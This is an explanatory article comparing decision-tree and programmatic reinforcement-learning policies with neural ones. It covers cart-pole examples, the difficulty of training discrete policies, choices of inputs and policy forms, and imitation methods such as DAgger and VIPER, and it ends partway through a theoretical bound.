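# Decision-tree and programmatic policies versus neural policies in reinforcement learning

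## Policies, decision trees and programs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a piece of software, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that turns its observations into actions is its policy. The agent has to find a policy that collects a lot of reward over time, without being told which actions were right.

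For the past decade, the policy has usually been a neural network (a neural policy). Neural policies have matched or beaten people at a number of games and control tasks, but nobody can tell what one will do by looking at it. The alternative is to write the policy as a decision tree (a tree policy) or source code (a programmatic policy), which people already know how to read. The term "readable policies" covers both, but it describes only their form, and a person may still be unable to follow a particular one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted 88 works on interpretable policies, of which 34 build a simpler stand-in for an existing policy and 54 aim at a policy that is understandable in itself. Decision trees were the most common form.

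### A pole on a cart

Cart-pole is the standard first exercise in reinforcement learning. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right along a track. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of the usual software version, lists the four inputs that make up the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle from vertical and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, push left and push right, always with the same force. It earns one point per step, and the episode (one attempt) ends when the pole tilts past 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center, or when time runs out.

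Episodes last at most 200 steps in the older version of the task and 500 in the newer one, so a perfect score is 200 in the early experiments and 500 in most later ones. Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?* describes a one-kilogram cart and a 100-gram pole, with 50 decisions a second, so 200 steps is four seconds of balancing.

The return is the total reward in an episode, which in cart-pole is the number of steps the pole stays up. Many algorithms maximize a discounted version, in which a reward *k* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*k*. With the common choice γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps ahead counts as about 0.37.

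Two more quantities come up constantly. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return it can expect if it takes that action once and follows the policy afterward. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, write them this way for a policy π at step *t*:

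$$V_t(s) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s, \pi(s), s')\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$Q_t(s,a) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s')\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, and *P* is the probability that a given action leads from *s* to the next state *s′*. The two lines differ only in the first action, which is the policy's own choice in the upper line and any action *a* in the lower.

Suppose a policy never drops the pole and 100 steps remain. When the pole is upright, pushing left and pushing right both have a Q-value of about 100, because the policy can undo a bad push on the next step. When the pole is at 10 degrees and still tipping right, a push to the right might have a Q-value of 100 and a push to the left a Q-value of 3. The gap between Q-values therefore measures how much the choice matters. Bastani and colleagues call a state critical when a wrong action there loses all the remaining reward.

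### How a neural policy learns

A deep Q-network takes the state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random exploration. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the estimate for the chosen action closer to a better-informed figure, which is the reward received plus the highest estimate in the next state.

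Policy-gradient methods work on the action probabilities themselves. The network outputs, say, a 50% chance of pushing left. The algorithm runs this policy for a while and estimates each action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state, or how much better the action was than the policy's usual behavior there. Then it shifts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely. The most widely used method of this kind is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which limits the size of each shift. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, give its objective as

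$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where *r* is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, *Â* is the estimated advantage, and ε is typically 0.2. If the old probability of a good push was 0.5, the objective gains nothing from raising it beyond 0.6 in one round.

Deep Q-networks and PPO both depend on gradient descent, which computes how a tiny change to each weight would alter the objective, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that improves it. The result is a long list of numbers. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a cart-pole network with 38,531 of them. Vos and Verwer used a smaller network, with two layers of 64 neurons and about 4,600 numbers.

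Each action from such a network depends on thousands of weights at once, and no particular weight stands for a condition like "the pole is leaning left." Anyone with patience could inspect the weights and work out a single action by hand, but finding out how the policy behaves near the end of the track generally requires running it there and observing what it does.

### The same job done by a tree

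Compare a rule that *BASIL* (2025) found by evolutionary search. As a tree it looks like this:

```
pole angle > -0.02?
├── no:  push left
└── yes: angular velocity > -0.30?
         ├── no:  push left
         └── yes: push right
```

And as a program:

```
if angle > -0.02 and angular_velocity > -0.30:
    push right
else:
    push left
```

The tree scored the full 500 points in the test episodes. Each question in the tree is a node. Each node here compares one input with a fixed number, called the threshold, and this kind of comparison is called an axis-aligned split. The endpoints, which give the actions, are called leaves, and this tree has three. Its depth, the number of questions on the longest path from top to bottom, is two.

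Any tree translates into if-else statements in this way. Programs can also do things that a plain tree can't, such as combining several inputs in one condition or using observations from earlier steps. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, trained a cart-pole program with a single condition, which also scores 500:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity
   - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0:
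    push left
else:
    push right
```

If the pole is tilted 0.05 radians to the left and everything else is zero, the sum is −0.16 + 0.33 = 0.17, so the program pushes left. The program is shorter than the tree, but following it takes arithmetic.

A very small tree can be enough for cart-pole. In Bastani and colleagues' variant, where the cart has to travel right while keeping the pole up, a tree with one axis-aligned split and two leaves scored a perfect 200, matching the neural policy it imitated. On the ordinary task, Vos and Verwer's trees averaged 493.75 and PPO's networks 492.62, a tie given the spread between runs. These results mostly reflect how easy cart-pole is. When the pole starts hanging below the cart and the agent has to swing it up first, Vos and Verwer's trees needed between 64 and 128 leaves to get close to the best return.

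### Three claims for readable policies

People who build readable policies usually argue that humans can inspect them, that solvers can check them, and that they may hold up better in unfamiliar situations. Each claim needs testing, because the form of a policy alone doesn't show whether it is true.

For a policy to be open to inspection, Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, require it to be compact enough to read and simulate, as well as explicit in form. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, point out that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability. They distinguish how hard it is to reproduce one decision from how hard it is to read the whole policy. One decision in a deep tree can be easy to reproduce, since it uses only one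 path, even when the tree is practically impossible to read as a whole. User studies that they cite found trees easier to understand than models built from equations, but they also cite the argument that a compact network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree.

One way to test whether people understand a policy is to ask them questions about it. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) includes a questionnaire that shows a decision tree for cart-pole, gives a pole velocity, a pole angle and a cart position, and asks which way the tree would push. It also asks about the policy as a whole, namely whether the tree treats left and right symmetrically. Much of the literature does not include such tests. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), for example, calls programmatic policies more interpretable than neural ones because of how they are designed, and leaves studies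 with human subjects to future work.

Even tiny policies can be described inaccurately. *BASIL* describes its rule as pushing right when the angular velocity is positive, but the threshold is −0.30, so the rule also pushes right while the pole is swinging slowly to the left. Vos and Verwer explain a four-leaf cart-pole tree path by path, but their explanation, taken literally, amounts to "push toward the side the pole is leaning." That rule would need only one split, and the tree has three, so the explanation leaves out whatever the exact thresholds contribute. If experts can paraphrase a three-node tree this loosely, they are unlikely to describe a tree with several hundred nodes more accurately.

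An axis-aligned tree divides the state space into boxes with one action in each, so questions about its behavior become linear inequalities that standard solvers can handle. Verification here means proving mathematically that the policy has a stated property in all the states covered. The proof does not cover properties that nobody stated, and when the property concerns what happens in the world (for example, that the pole never falls), the proof also relies on a model of the physics.

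Evidence is mixed on whether programs and trees handle unfamiliar situations better than neural policies do (out-of-distribution generalization). Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs to drive a simulated race car. The programs performed worse than the neural policies but transferred more easily to unseen tracks. The suggested reason is that a restricted language leaves less room for overfitting. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained a tree to cross a small grid containing lava. The tree solved the task every time, but the agent got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava, because the tree had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. Neural policies failed in the same way, though reading the tree revealed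 the problem before the test confirmed it.

### Why gradient descent does not apply directly

Small trees can do well, but training them the way networks are trained is difficult. Gradient descent needs an objective that responds smoothly to small changes, and trees and programs are discrete. Every method in the field has to deal with this problem.

If the first threshold in the cart-pole tree moves from −0.02 to −0.0201, most likely no state in the episode falls between the two numbers, so every action and the return stay the same. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the threshold. If the threshold moves a bit further, some state lands on the other side, the action flips from left to right, and the return may jump. Other parts of the tree, such as whether a node tests the angle or the velocity, can't be adjusted gradually at all. Changes near the top are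 especially disruptive because they change which states reach the nodes below. Verma and colleagues describe the space of programs as "nonsmooth" for this reason.

A natural fix is to soften the policy during training. Instead of treating a condition as simply true or false, the program takes the "if" branch with a probability given by the S-shaped function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). In the example above, where the condition came to 0.17, the program would push left with a probability of 0.54 instead of with certainty. Hu and colleagues also soften the program's structure by training a weighted blend of many possible programs, so that everything has a gradient. But a person can't read the blend, so it has to be rounded off to a single program after training.

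Rounding can be expensive. Marton and colleagues trained soft trees on cart-pole that averaged a perfect 500, and after conversion to ordinary trees the average was 128. Hu and colleagues derive where the loss comes from. Let *m* be the share of probability in the blend that belonged to branches deleted in rounding, and let *Q*~del~ and *Q*~keep~ be the average Q-values of following the deleted branches and the surviving ones. The change in expected return is

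$$J(\tilde{\pi}) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[\, m\,(Q_{\text{keep}}(s) - Q_{\text{del}}(s))\,\right]$$

with the average taken over the states that the rounded program visits. Rounding is harmless if the deleted branches carried little weight or were no better than the ones that remain. Otherwise the loss accumulates over the episode: at γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 100. More training doesn't necessarily repair the damage, either. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, Hu and colleagues rounded off a program halfway through training with an earlier method, and the second half never recovered what the rounding had cost.

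### Four routes

Researchers have found four main ways around this.

Extraction methods train a neural policy in the normal way, then fit a tree or program to the actions it chooses. The second step is easier for trees, because fitting a tree to labeled examples is an old problem with good algorithms that need no gradients. The best-known extraction method is VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues. The drawback of extraction is that the result depends on the neural policy. Vos and Verwer found that VIPER failed on tasks where its deep Q-network had learned a bad policy.

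Direct training improves the tree's reward without a teacher, using gradient information indirectly. Vos and Verwer compute how the tree's action probabilities should change, then grow a new tree to match. Marton and colleagues use an ordinary hard tree to choose actions but calculate gradients as if its rounding steps weren't there.

Program search looks for a program's structure without using gradients. The researcher defines a policy language, a small grammar of allowed conditions and actions, and the search then makes changes to a program and keeps those that help. Hu and colleagues object that this wastes data, because the search discards the step-by-step experience from each trial. Verma and colleagues found that return was too irregular to guide such a search, so they instead used how closely a program's actions matched those of a neural policy, which makes their method partly extraction.

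The newest approach is to have a language model write the code. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, a model proposes programs within an evolutionary search and gets visual feedback on how they behave. A coding agent goes further and writes, runs and revises the policy over many rounds. In May 2026 Jiayi Weng, writing as trinkle23897 in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, described how OpenAI's Codex raised a program's score in the Atari game Breakout from 387 to the maximum of 864 by studying its failures and editing the code, without training a network. Weng doesn't expect this to work everywhere, and names complex perception and long-horizon generalization as weaknesses. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, one run scored 400 points with a fixed sequence of 86 moves and hardly any reaction to what was on the screen.

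## Choosing the inputs and the form of the policy

In cart-pole, the agent receives four named numbers, but in an Atari game it receives a picture. The standard setup shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 gray pixels and stacks the last four, which makes 28,224 numbers. A tree could test whether the pixel in row 40, column 17 is bright, but the answer would mean very little, because the ball can be anywhere. A rule like "move up if the ball is above the paddle" needs the heights of the ball and the paddle, and a separate program, called a detector, has to work these out from the picture.

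Anyone who wants a readable policy has to decide before learning starts which named quantities the policy uses as inputs and what form its rules take. These decisions affect each other because a well-chosen input can make the policy's structure much simpler.

### From pixels to named quantities

Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree with 769 nodes that gets a perfect score of 21 every time in Atari Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They list its inputs as the ball's position and velocity (two numbers each) and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's own paddle. That makes eight numbers, although they describe the inputs as seven-dimensional. The tree used only these numbers to imitate its teacher, a deep Q-network that chose actions from the game's images.

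Any proof about this tree takes the extracted numbers as given. If the extraction step places the ball ten pixels too low, the tree applies its rule correctly to the wrong position, and the proof still holds. Bastani and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most proofs need a model of the world that uses such numbers anyway.

Bastani and colleagues' inputs leave out the opponent's paddle, so a tree restricted to them could not have learned a shortcut that Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes agents called SCoBots, which have three stages: a list of objects, a set of relations between them such as distance and speed, and a tree that picks the action. In Pong, the tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely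 ignored the ball. The game makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent played no better than chance, and so did neural policies trained on pixels. Deleting the opponent from the agent's inputs fixed the problem.

Most of this research gets its objects from tools that don't have to learn to detect them. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides two methods. One filters each frame by color, which works because Atari objects come in a few fixed colors. The other reads the console's 128 bytes of memory and is about 50 times faster. To find out what each byte represented, the researchers let agents play, compared the bytes with the positions of objects on the screen, and changed bytes to see what moved. At release, the two methods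 covered 46 and 44 games. On seven games, memory reading averaged a detection score (F1, which penalizes both missed and false objects) of 93.9 out of 100, compared with 77.3 and 31.5 for two learned detectors. *OCAtari* treats walls and mazes as background, so its object list for Ms. Pac-Man does not include the maze.

The newest tool, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), needs no object detection. It provides rewritten versions of more than 45 Atari games in which positions and velocities come directly from the game state. On a single GPU, 100 million steps of training take under 17 minutes with these inputs and just under an hour with pixels. This is convenient for research, but a robot with a camera has no game state to read. Outside Atari, one current option is the pipeline in *SegDAC* (2025), where one pretrained model detects objects named in a short list, such as "robot"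 and "cube", and a second outlines them. Someone would still have to turn the outlines into quantities such as distances before a readable policy could use them.

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, measured how much a real detector can lower scores by giving if-then rule policies either perfect object positions or the output of a detector trained without labels. In Boxing, the best rule policy scored 91.2 with perfect positions and 51.8 with the detector. In Pong, the best scores were 15.0 and 14.4, but with a smaller teacher network the score fell from 10.6 to −3.8. The detector also mistook many of the trees in Skiing for the player. Milder errors may matter less. Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of objects from SCoBots at random and shifted the rest by a few pixels, and performance dropped noticeably only in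 Kangaroo. They used neural policies on top of the object list, so the test doesn't show that trees are equally tolerant.

A network can also supply inputs that have no names. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, compressed Ms. Pac-Man frames into 16 numbers and fitted trees to them. The trees kept almost all of the return of two neural teachers. A typical path checks whether feature F13 is at most 0.81, then whether F7 is at most 1.97, then whether F11 is at most 20.08, and ends in action 7. A reader can follow this path without learning whether Ms. Pac-Man is running from a ghost, and a proof about F13 would have the same defect. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the "semantic opacity" of these features.

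### Seven forms

With the inputs settled, the rules can take several forms. Each makes some behavior cheap to write down and other behavior expensive or impossible.

| Form | Cheap to express | Costly or impossible | Reading and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree | Limits on single inputs | Comparisons between inputs; smoothly varying actions | Each node is plain and solvers handle the boxes well, but the tree can get very large |
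| Tree with several inputs per node | Comparisons and weighted sums | Curved boundaries; smoothly varying actions | Fewer nodes, each harder to picture; conditions remain linear |
| Tree with linear formulas at the leaves | Actions in proportion to the inputs | Curved responses, except piece by piece | Some arithmetic at each leaf; still linear within each region |
| Closed-form expression | Smooth control with one formula | Abrupt switches; unordered actions, unless each gets its own formula | Compact, but inputs interact; nonlinear terms make proofs harder |
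| State machine | Phases and repetition | Memory without a fixed limit | Each mode is simple, but one has to follow sequences of modes |
| Small language with loops | "Repeat until" behavior | Whatever the grammar leaves out | Short programs; proofs must cover every possible number of loop passes |
| Ordinary Python | Any algorithm and data structure | No computable policy, given enough time and memory | Anything from plain to unreadable; no method can check every program |

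### The staircase problem

An example with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each ranging from 0 to 1, shows the difference between the first two rows. Suppose the correct action is to push right when *x* + *y* > 1 and left otherwise. The boundary between the two actions is a diagonal line across the square of possible inputs. A tree whose nodes can combine inputs represents this policy exactly with one test.

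An axis-aligned tree can only draw horizontal and vertical lines, so it has to approximate the diagonal with steps. Cut the square into *n* vertical strips and give each strip one threshold on *y*. Within a strip the diagonal drops by 1/*n*. The best threshold runs through the middle of that drop and leaves two small triangles on the wrong side, each with two sides of length 1/(2*n*) and an area of 1/(8*n*²). Over all the strips, the misclassified area is

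$$n \cdot 2 \cdot \frac{1}{8n^2} = \frac{1}{4n}$$

Limiting the error to 1% therefore requires 25 strips. The tree needs 24 nodes to find the right strip and 25 more for the thresholds, so it has 49 internal nodes and 50 leaves. Tracing one decision takes at most six tests, but a reader of the whole tree would have to notice that the 50 leaves together approximate one straight line.

More inputs make this much worse. With *d* inputs, the strips become columns. Cutting each input except the last into *k* intervals gives *k*^(*d*−1) columns, while the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/*k*. For the rule "push right if the last input is larger than the average of the others," this construction takes 50 leaves at 1% error with two inputs, 578 with three and 5,488 with four. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of leaves with two inputs and multiplies it by eight with four. A tree whose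 nodes can combine inputs needs only one test for this rule, however many inputs there are.

These figures assume that all states are equally likely. A policy that balances a pole keeps returning to the boundary between pushing left and pushing right, so its share of wrong actions could be well above 1%.

Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, describe the same staircase and explain why people accept it. With 1,000 examples and four inputs, there are at most 4,000 different axis-aligned splits, few enough for a computer to try them all, but up to about 660 billion slanted ones. Finding the slanted split with the fewest errors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, so practical algorithms look for a good split instead of the best one. Murthy and colleagues also warn that a slanted tree with fewer leaves may contain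 more information overall, because each node holds several numbers.

The staircase is an obstacle in Atari games. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that no axis-aligned tree on object positions came close to its neural teacher, even with many nodes. When they let nodes test the difference between two inputs, trees with 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers on six of eight games. These nodes are still readable because the difference between two positions is a distance, or a speed if they are the same object's positions at successive moments.

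Using pairs of inputs gives the tree-fitting step many more candidates to consider. Seaquest has 172 inputs and therefore 14,706 possible pairs, and the tree-fitting step ran out of memory in games of this size. Removing inputs that never change left 54 inputs, or 1,431 pairs.

Alternatively, the policy can receive *x* + *y* as an input, so that a tree can represent the diagonal with one axis-aligned node. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the precomputed relations from SCoBots, tree policies got worse on six of nine games. Neural policies, which can compute quantities such as distance internally, got worse on only one.

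A weighted sum is much easier to read when the sum itself means something. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses slanted nodes for bridge maintenance, where the inputs describe the condition of a bridge's parts. A weighted sum of these inputs closely resembles the bridge health index that engineers already use, and comparing it with a threshold resembles an ordinary trigger for repairs. A weighted sum of a dozen unrelated inputs has no such interpretation.

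### Formulas instead of fixed actions

A tree whose leaves each give a fixed number also produces a staircase in its output. If the correct action is a force equal to *x*, such a tree needs 50 leaves to stay within 0.01 of it, while one leaf containing the formula "force = *x*" is exact. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a regression tree with 9,757 nodes to get a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for its teacher. For a version of cart-pole with continuous force, they got a perfect score from a three-node tree with linear formulas at the leaves.

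*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines slanted nodes with linear leaves, then merges neighboring leaves that can share a formula. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, this reduced the policy to two rules that perform as well as the neural policy. The force is 0.8*x* + 0.4 if any of three conditions holds and 0.6*x* − 0.5*v* − 0.9 otherwise, where *x* is position and *v* is velocity, both scaled to between 0 and 1. With this scaling, the first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the policy is mostly a rule for when to switch direction.

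They count 16 parameters in this policy: five coefficients in the conditions, six uses of a condition in the rules, and five coefficients in the formulas. Counting only rules would give two, so papers that count only rules or leaves will make formula-heavy policies look simpler than they are.

Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's policies performed at least as well as axis-aligned trees. They were also much smaller, except on half-cheetah, where the axis-aligned tree was not much larger but performed far worse. The evidence on readability is weaker because it comes from six language models, which unanimously preferred ORCAID's rules on seven tasks. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a survey of people to future work.

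A closed-form expression replaces the tree with a single formula for all states. This suits smooth control but fails badly when actions are unordered labels. Qian and colleagues fitted a single linear formula to teacher policies for the Atari game Road Runner and rounded its output to the nearest of 18 action numbers. The return fell to roughly zero, because the numbers have no meaningful order and action 7 is not halfway between actions 6 and 8. Fitting a separate formula for each action and choosing the action with the highest score achieved 90.5% of one teacher's return and 107.0% of another's.

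Longer expressions are also hard to explain. Kohler and colleagues criticize work that uses a language model to explain polynomial policies, because the explanation may come from the model's prior knowledge of the task instead of from the polynomial.

### Memory

Every form discussed so far is reactive, meaning the same input always produces the same action. In Pong, a reactive policy that receives only the ball's current position cannot distinguish an approaching ball from a departing one. Bastani and colleagues solve this without giving the tree a memory, by including velocity, acceleration and jerk in its inputs. These are computed from two, three and four successive positions, respectively.

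Sometimes the missing fact is what the agent was doing. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, discuss a car that must leave a tight parking space by shuffling forward and back. Halfway between the neighboring cars, the distances are the same in both directions of travel. A reactive tree must choose the same action both times, so it can't complete the shuffle. Adding the last action as an input changes that, as in this simplified tree with illustrative thresholds:

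```
last action was forward?
├── yes: gap ahead > 0.30?
│        ├── yes: drive forward
│        └── no:  drive back
└── no:  gap behind > 0.30?
         ├── yes: drive back
         └── no:  drive forward
```

Rajabpour and colleagues point out that a tree that receives the last action as input could encode the repetitive behavior, though they did not train one. They tested this input with neural policies in Karel, a grid world where the agent senses only the neighboring cells. On a staircase, going up and going down can look identical to the agent. A recurrent network, which has learned memory, averaged a return of 0.13 out of 1 on small staircases. A simpler network that received the last action scored 1.00 on small staircases and on a 100 by 100 grid.

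A policy that remembers only its last action can't distinguish driving forward to make room from driving forward to leave. A state machine can, because it stores a mode. It has a fixed set of modes, a rule δ(*m*, *s*) that gives the next mode from the current mode *m* and the observation *s*, and a rule α(*m*, *s*) that gives the action. In the parking example, the car drives forward and left in one mode until the gap ahead is at most 0.30, reverses to the right in another, and straightens in a third once it is clear. Each mode is easy to read, but to check the policy, a solver has to treat the mode as part of the state and work out which combinations can occur.

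Programs can store information about the past in other ways. The language Verma and colleagues use for racing lets a program read earlier sensor values. In the Karel language, which has "while" and "repeat" but no variables, the program's memory is its current position in the code. The loop "while the front is clear, move" works in a corridor of any length. But the agent perceives only what the grammar provides, such as whether there is a wall ahead or a marker beneath it, and it cannot store a map.

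Python has no such limit. Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze with few walls, where following a wall doesn't work and the agent has to remember where it has been. A recurrent network earned an average return of 0.09 on the training size and 0.11 on a larger maze. An evolutionary search in which a language model wrote Python programs produced breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of places to explore, and this program scored 1.00 on both sizes. The comparison slightly favors the program because it rests on a single run and breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, which a robot could not do.

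A policy written in Python is not necessarily hard to check. Kohler and colleagues convert their trees into Python so that experts can edit them, and a solver can still treat the result as a tree. Checking becomes difficult when programs have unbounded loops and growing data structures. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it finishes, so someone who needs a proof has to restrict what the code may contain.

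## Extracting a tree from a trained network

Once the inputs are chosen, a tree (the student) can learn from the actions of a neural policy that already does the task well (the teacher).

Tree policies perform much better when they learn from a teacher. On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues compared extraction with fitted Q iteration, an older method that repeatedly retrains a tree policy without a teacher. After 200,000 episodes, fitted Q iteration still scored only 104.3 out of 200, while the extracted trees had a perfect score.

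### Why copying the record fails

The simplest extraction method, behavior cloning, records the teacher for a while and fits the student once. This is a problem because a policy's actions determine which states it reaches next.

A good cart-pole teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, so its record contains almost no states in which the pole leans by 8 degrees. A tree fitted to this record will sometimes push the wrong way, and the pole then leans further than it did under the teacher. The tree has no examples of this new state, so it takes the action of whichever leaf the state falls into. That action is likely to be another mistake, which moves the pole even further from the states in the record.

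Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed this drift when they trained linear models as students in two video games. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The student often ended up right against an obstacle, where the planner never went, and stayed stuck. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the student learned to steer from a human driver. Recording more laps did not stop the kart from falling off the track, because most of the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

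There is a bound on how bad this can get. Let *T* be the number of steps in an episode, and let each step cost at most 1. Let ε be the share of the teacher's states in which the student picks a different action. If *J* is the total cost of an episode, π\* the teacher and π̂ the student, then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

Over *T* steps, the chance that the student departs from the teacher at least once is at most *T*ε. After that, ε no longer applies, because it measures disagreement only in states the teacher visits, and the student may lose all the remaining reward, which is at most *T*. The expected loss is therefore at most *T*²ε. In a 500-step cart-pole episode, a student that disagrees with its teacher in one state out of 1,000 could lose 250 points on average, half the total. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues cite tasks in which the loss does grow with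 the square of *T*.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute that copying is inherently this fragile. Their student outputs a probability for each action, and training penalizes it heavily for giving a low probability to an action the teacher took. They prove that if the teacher is deterministic and the student uses the same rule at every step, the reward lost by copying grows only in proportion to *T*. They also prove that consulting the teacher during training can't improve on this without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the student's relative loss did not grow with episode length.

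This result matters less for trees, because it assumes that the student can represent the teacher's policy. A network that imitates another network may satisfy this condition, but a tree with 50 leaves usually can't reproduce a network with thousands of weights, so it will be wrong in some states however much data it gets. Foster and colleagues list this mismatch among the practical considerations that their comparison may not account for.

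### The student acts and the teacher labels

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The first round is the same as behavior cloning. In the second round, the student controls the game, and the teacher only labels each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. These labeled states join the dataset, a new student learns from all the data so far, and the process repeats. At the end, the researcher keeps the student that did best in validation.

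If an early student steers the kart toward the edge of the track, the dataset gains states near the edge and the right way to steer out of them. In Super Tux Kart, each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger's student covered an average distance of 2,980 per stage, out of about 4,250. Letting the teacher take over some of the time in the early rounds raised this slightly to 3,030. One likely reason is that the early data otherwise contained many examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

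*The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) points out that DAgger needs a teacher that can give its action in any state, so a set of recordings is not enough. A neural policy can do this easily, since each action takes one pass through the network. DAgger also needs an environment where poor student policies can fail safely, usually a simulator.

The bound for DAgger replaces one factor of *T* with a number *u*, which is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over right afterward:

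$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

ε~N~ is the lowest average error that any single student could have on the states collected over all *N* rounds, and O(1) stands for an amount that doesn't grow with *T*. If the teacher can always recover from a wrong push after losing three points, then *u* is 3, and the bound on the loss for an error rate of one in 1,000 over 500 steps is about 1.5 points plus the O(1) term. But if a wrong push can drop the pole, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is 250 points again.

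### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad. In cart-pole, this means that a tree may use up nodes on reproducing the teacher's choices when the pole is upright and either push would do. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to concentrate on the states where the choice matters. It works like this:

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes. In the first round this is the teacher, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
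2. Label every state in these episodes with the teacher's action.
3. Add the labeled states to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from all this data, giving each state a probability in proportion to its weight.
5. Fit a tree to the new training set.
6. After the last round, test the trees from all rounds and keep the best one.

Steps 1 to 3 are DAgger. The weight in step 4 is

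$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V* and *Q* are the teacher's value and Q-values. Since a good teacher picks the best action, this is the best Q-value in the state minus the worst. Consider three states with two actions each:

| State | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Weight | Share of the new training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| B | 10 | 2 | 8 | 98.8% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

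If the new training set has 1,000 entries, about 988 will be copies of state B and 12 will be copies of state A. State C won't appear, so the training set doesn't constrain what the tree does there. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) proves that a state with zero weight keeps zero weight in every later round, because the weights depend only on the teacher's Q-values and the teacher doesn't change.

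For step 5, VIPER uses CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top down. At each node, CART tries the available inputs and thresholds and picks the split that makes the two groups as uniform as possible. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label. Suppose 100 states reach a node, 60 labeled "left" and 40 labeled "right." The impurity is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. Now suppose a threshold sends 50 of the "left" states one way and the other 50 states the other way. The first group has an impurity of 0 and the second 0.32, for an average of 0.16. CART then repeats this process within each group.

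CART never uses the reward. The Q-values affect the tree only through the number of copies of each state in the training set, so VIPER can use an ordinary tree-fitting program.

### What the theory guarantees

Bastani and colleagues also analyze a general version of this method, called Q-DAgger, which works for any kind of student and puts the weights directly into the training loss. Its bound is

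$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T\,\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1)$$

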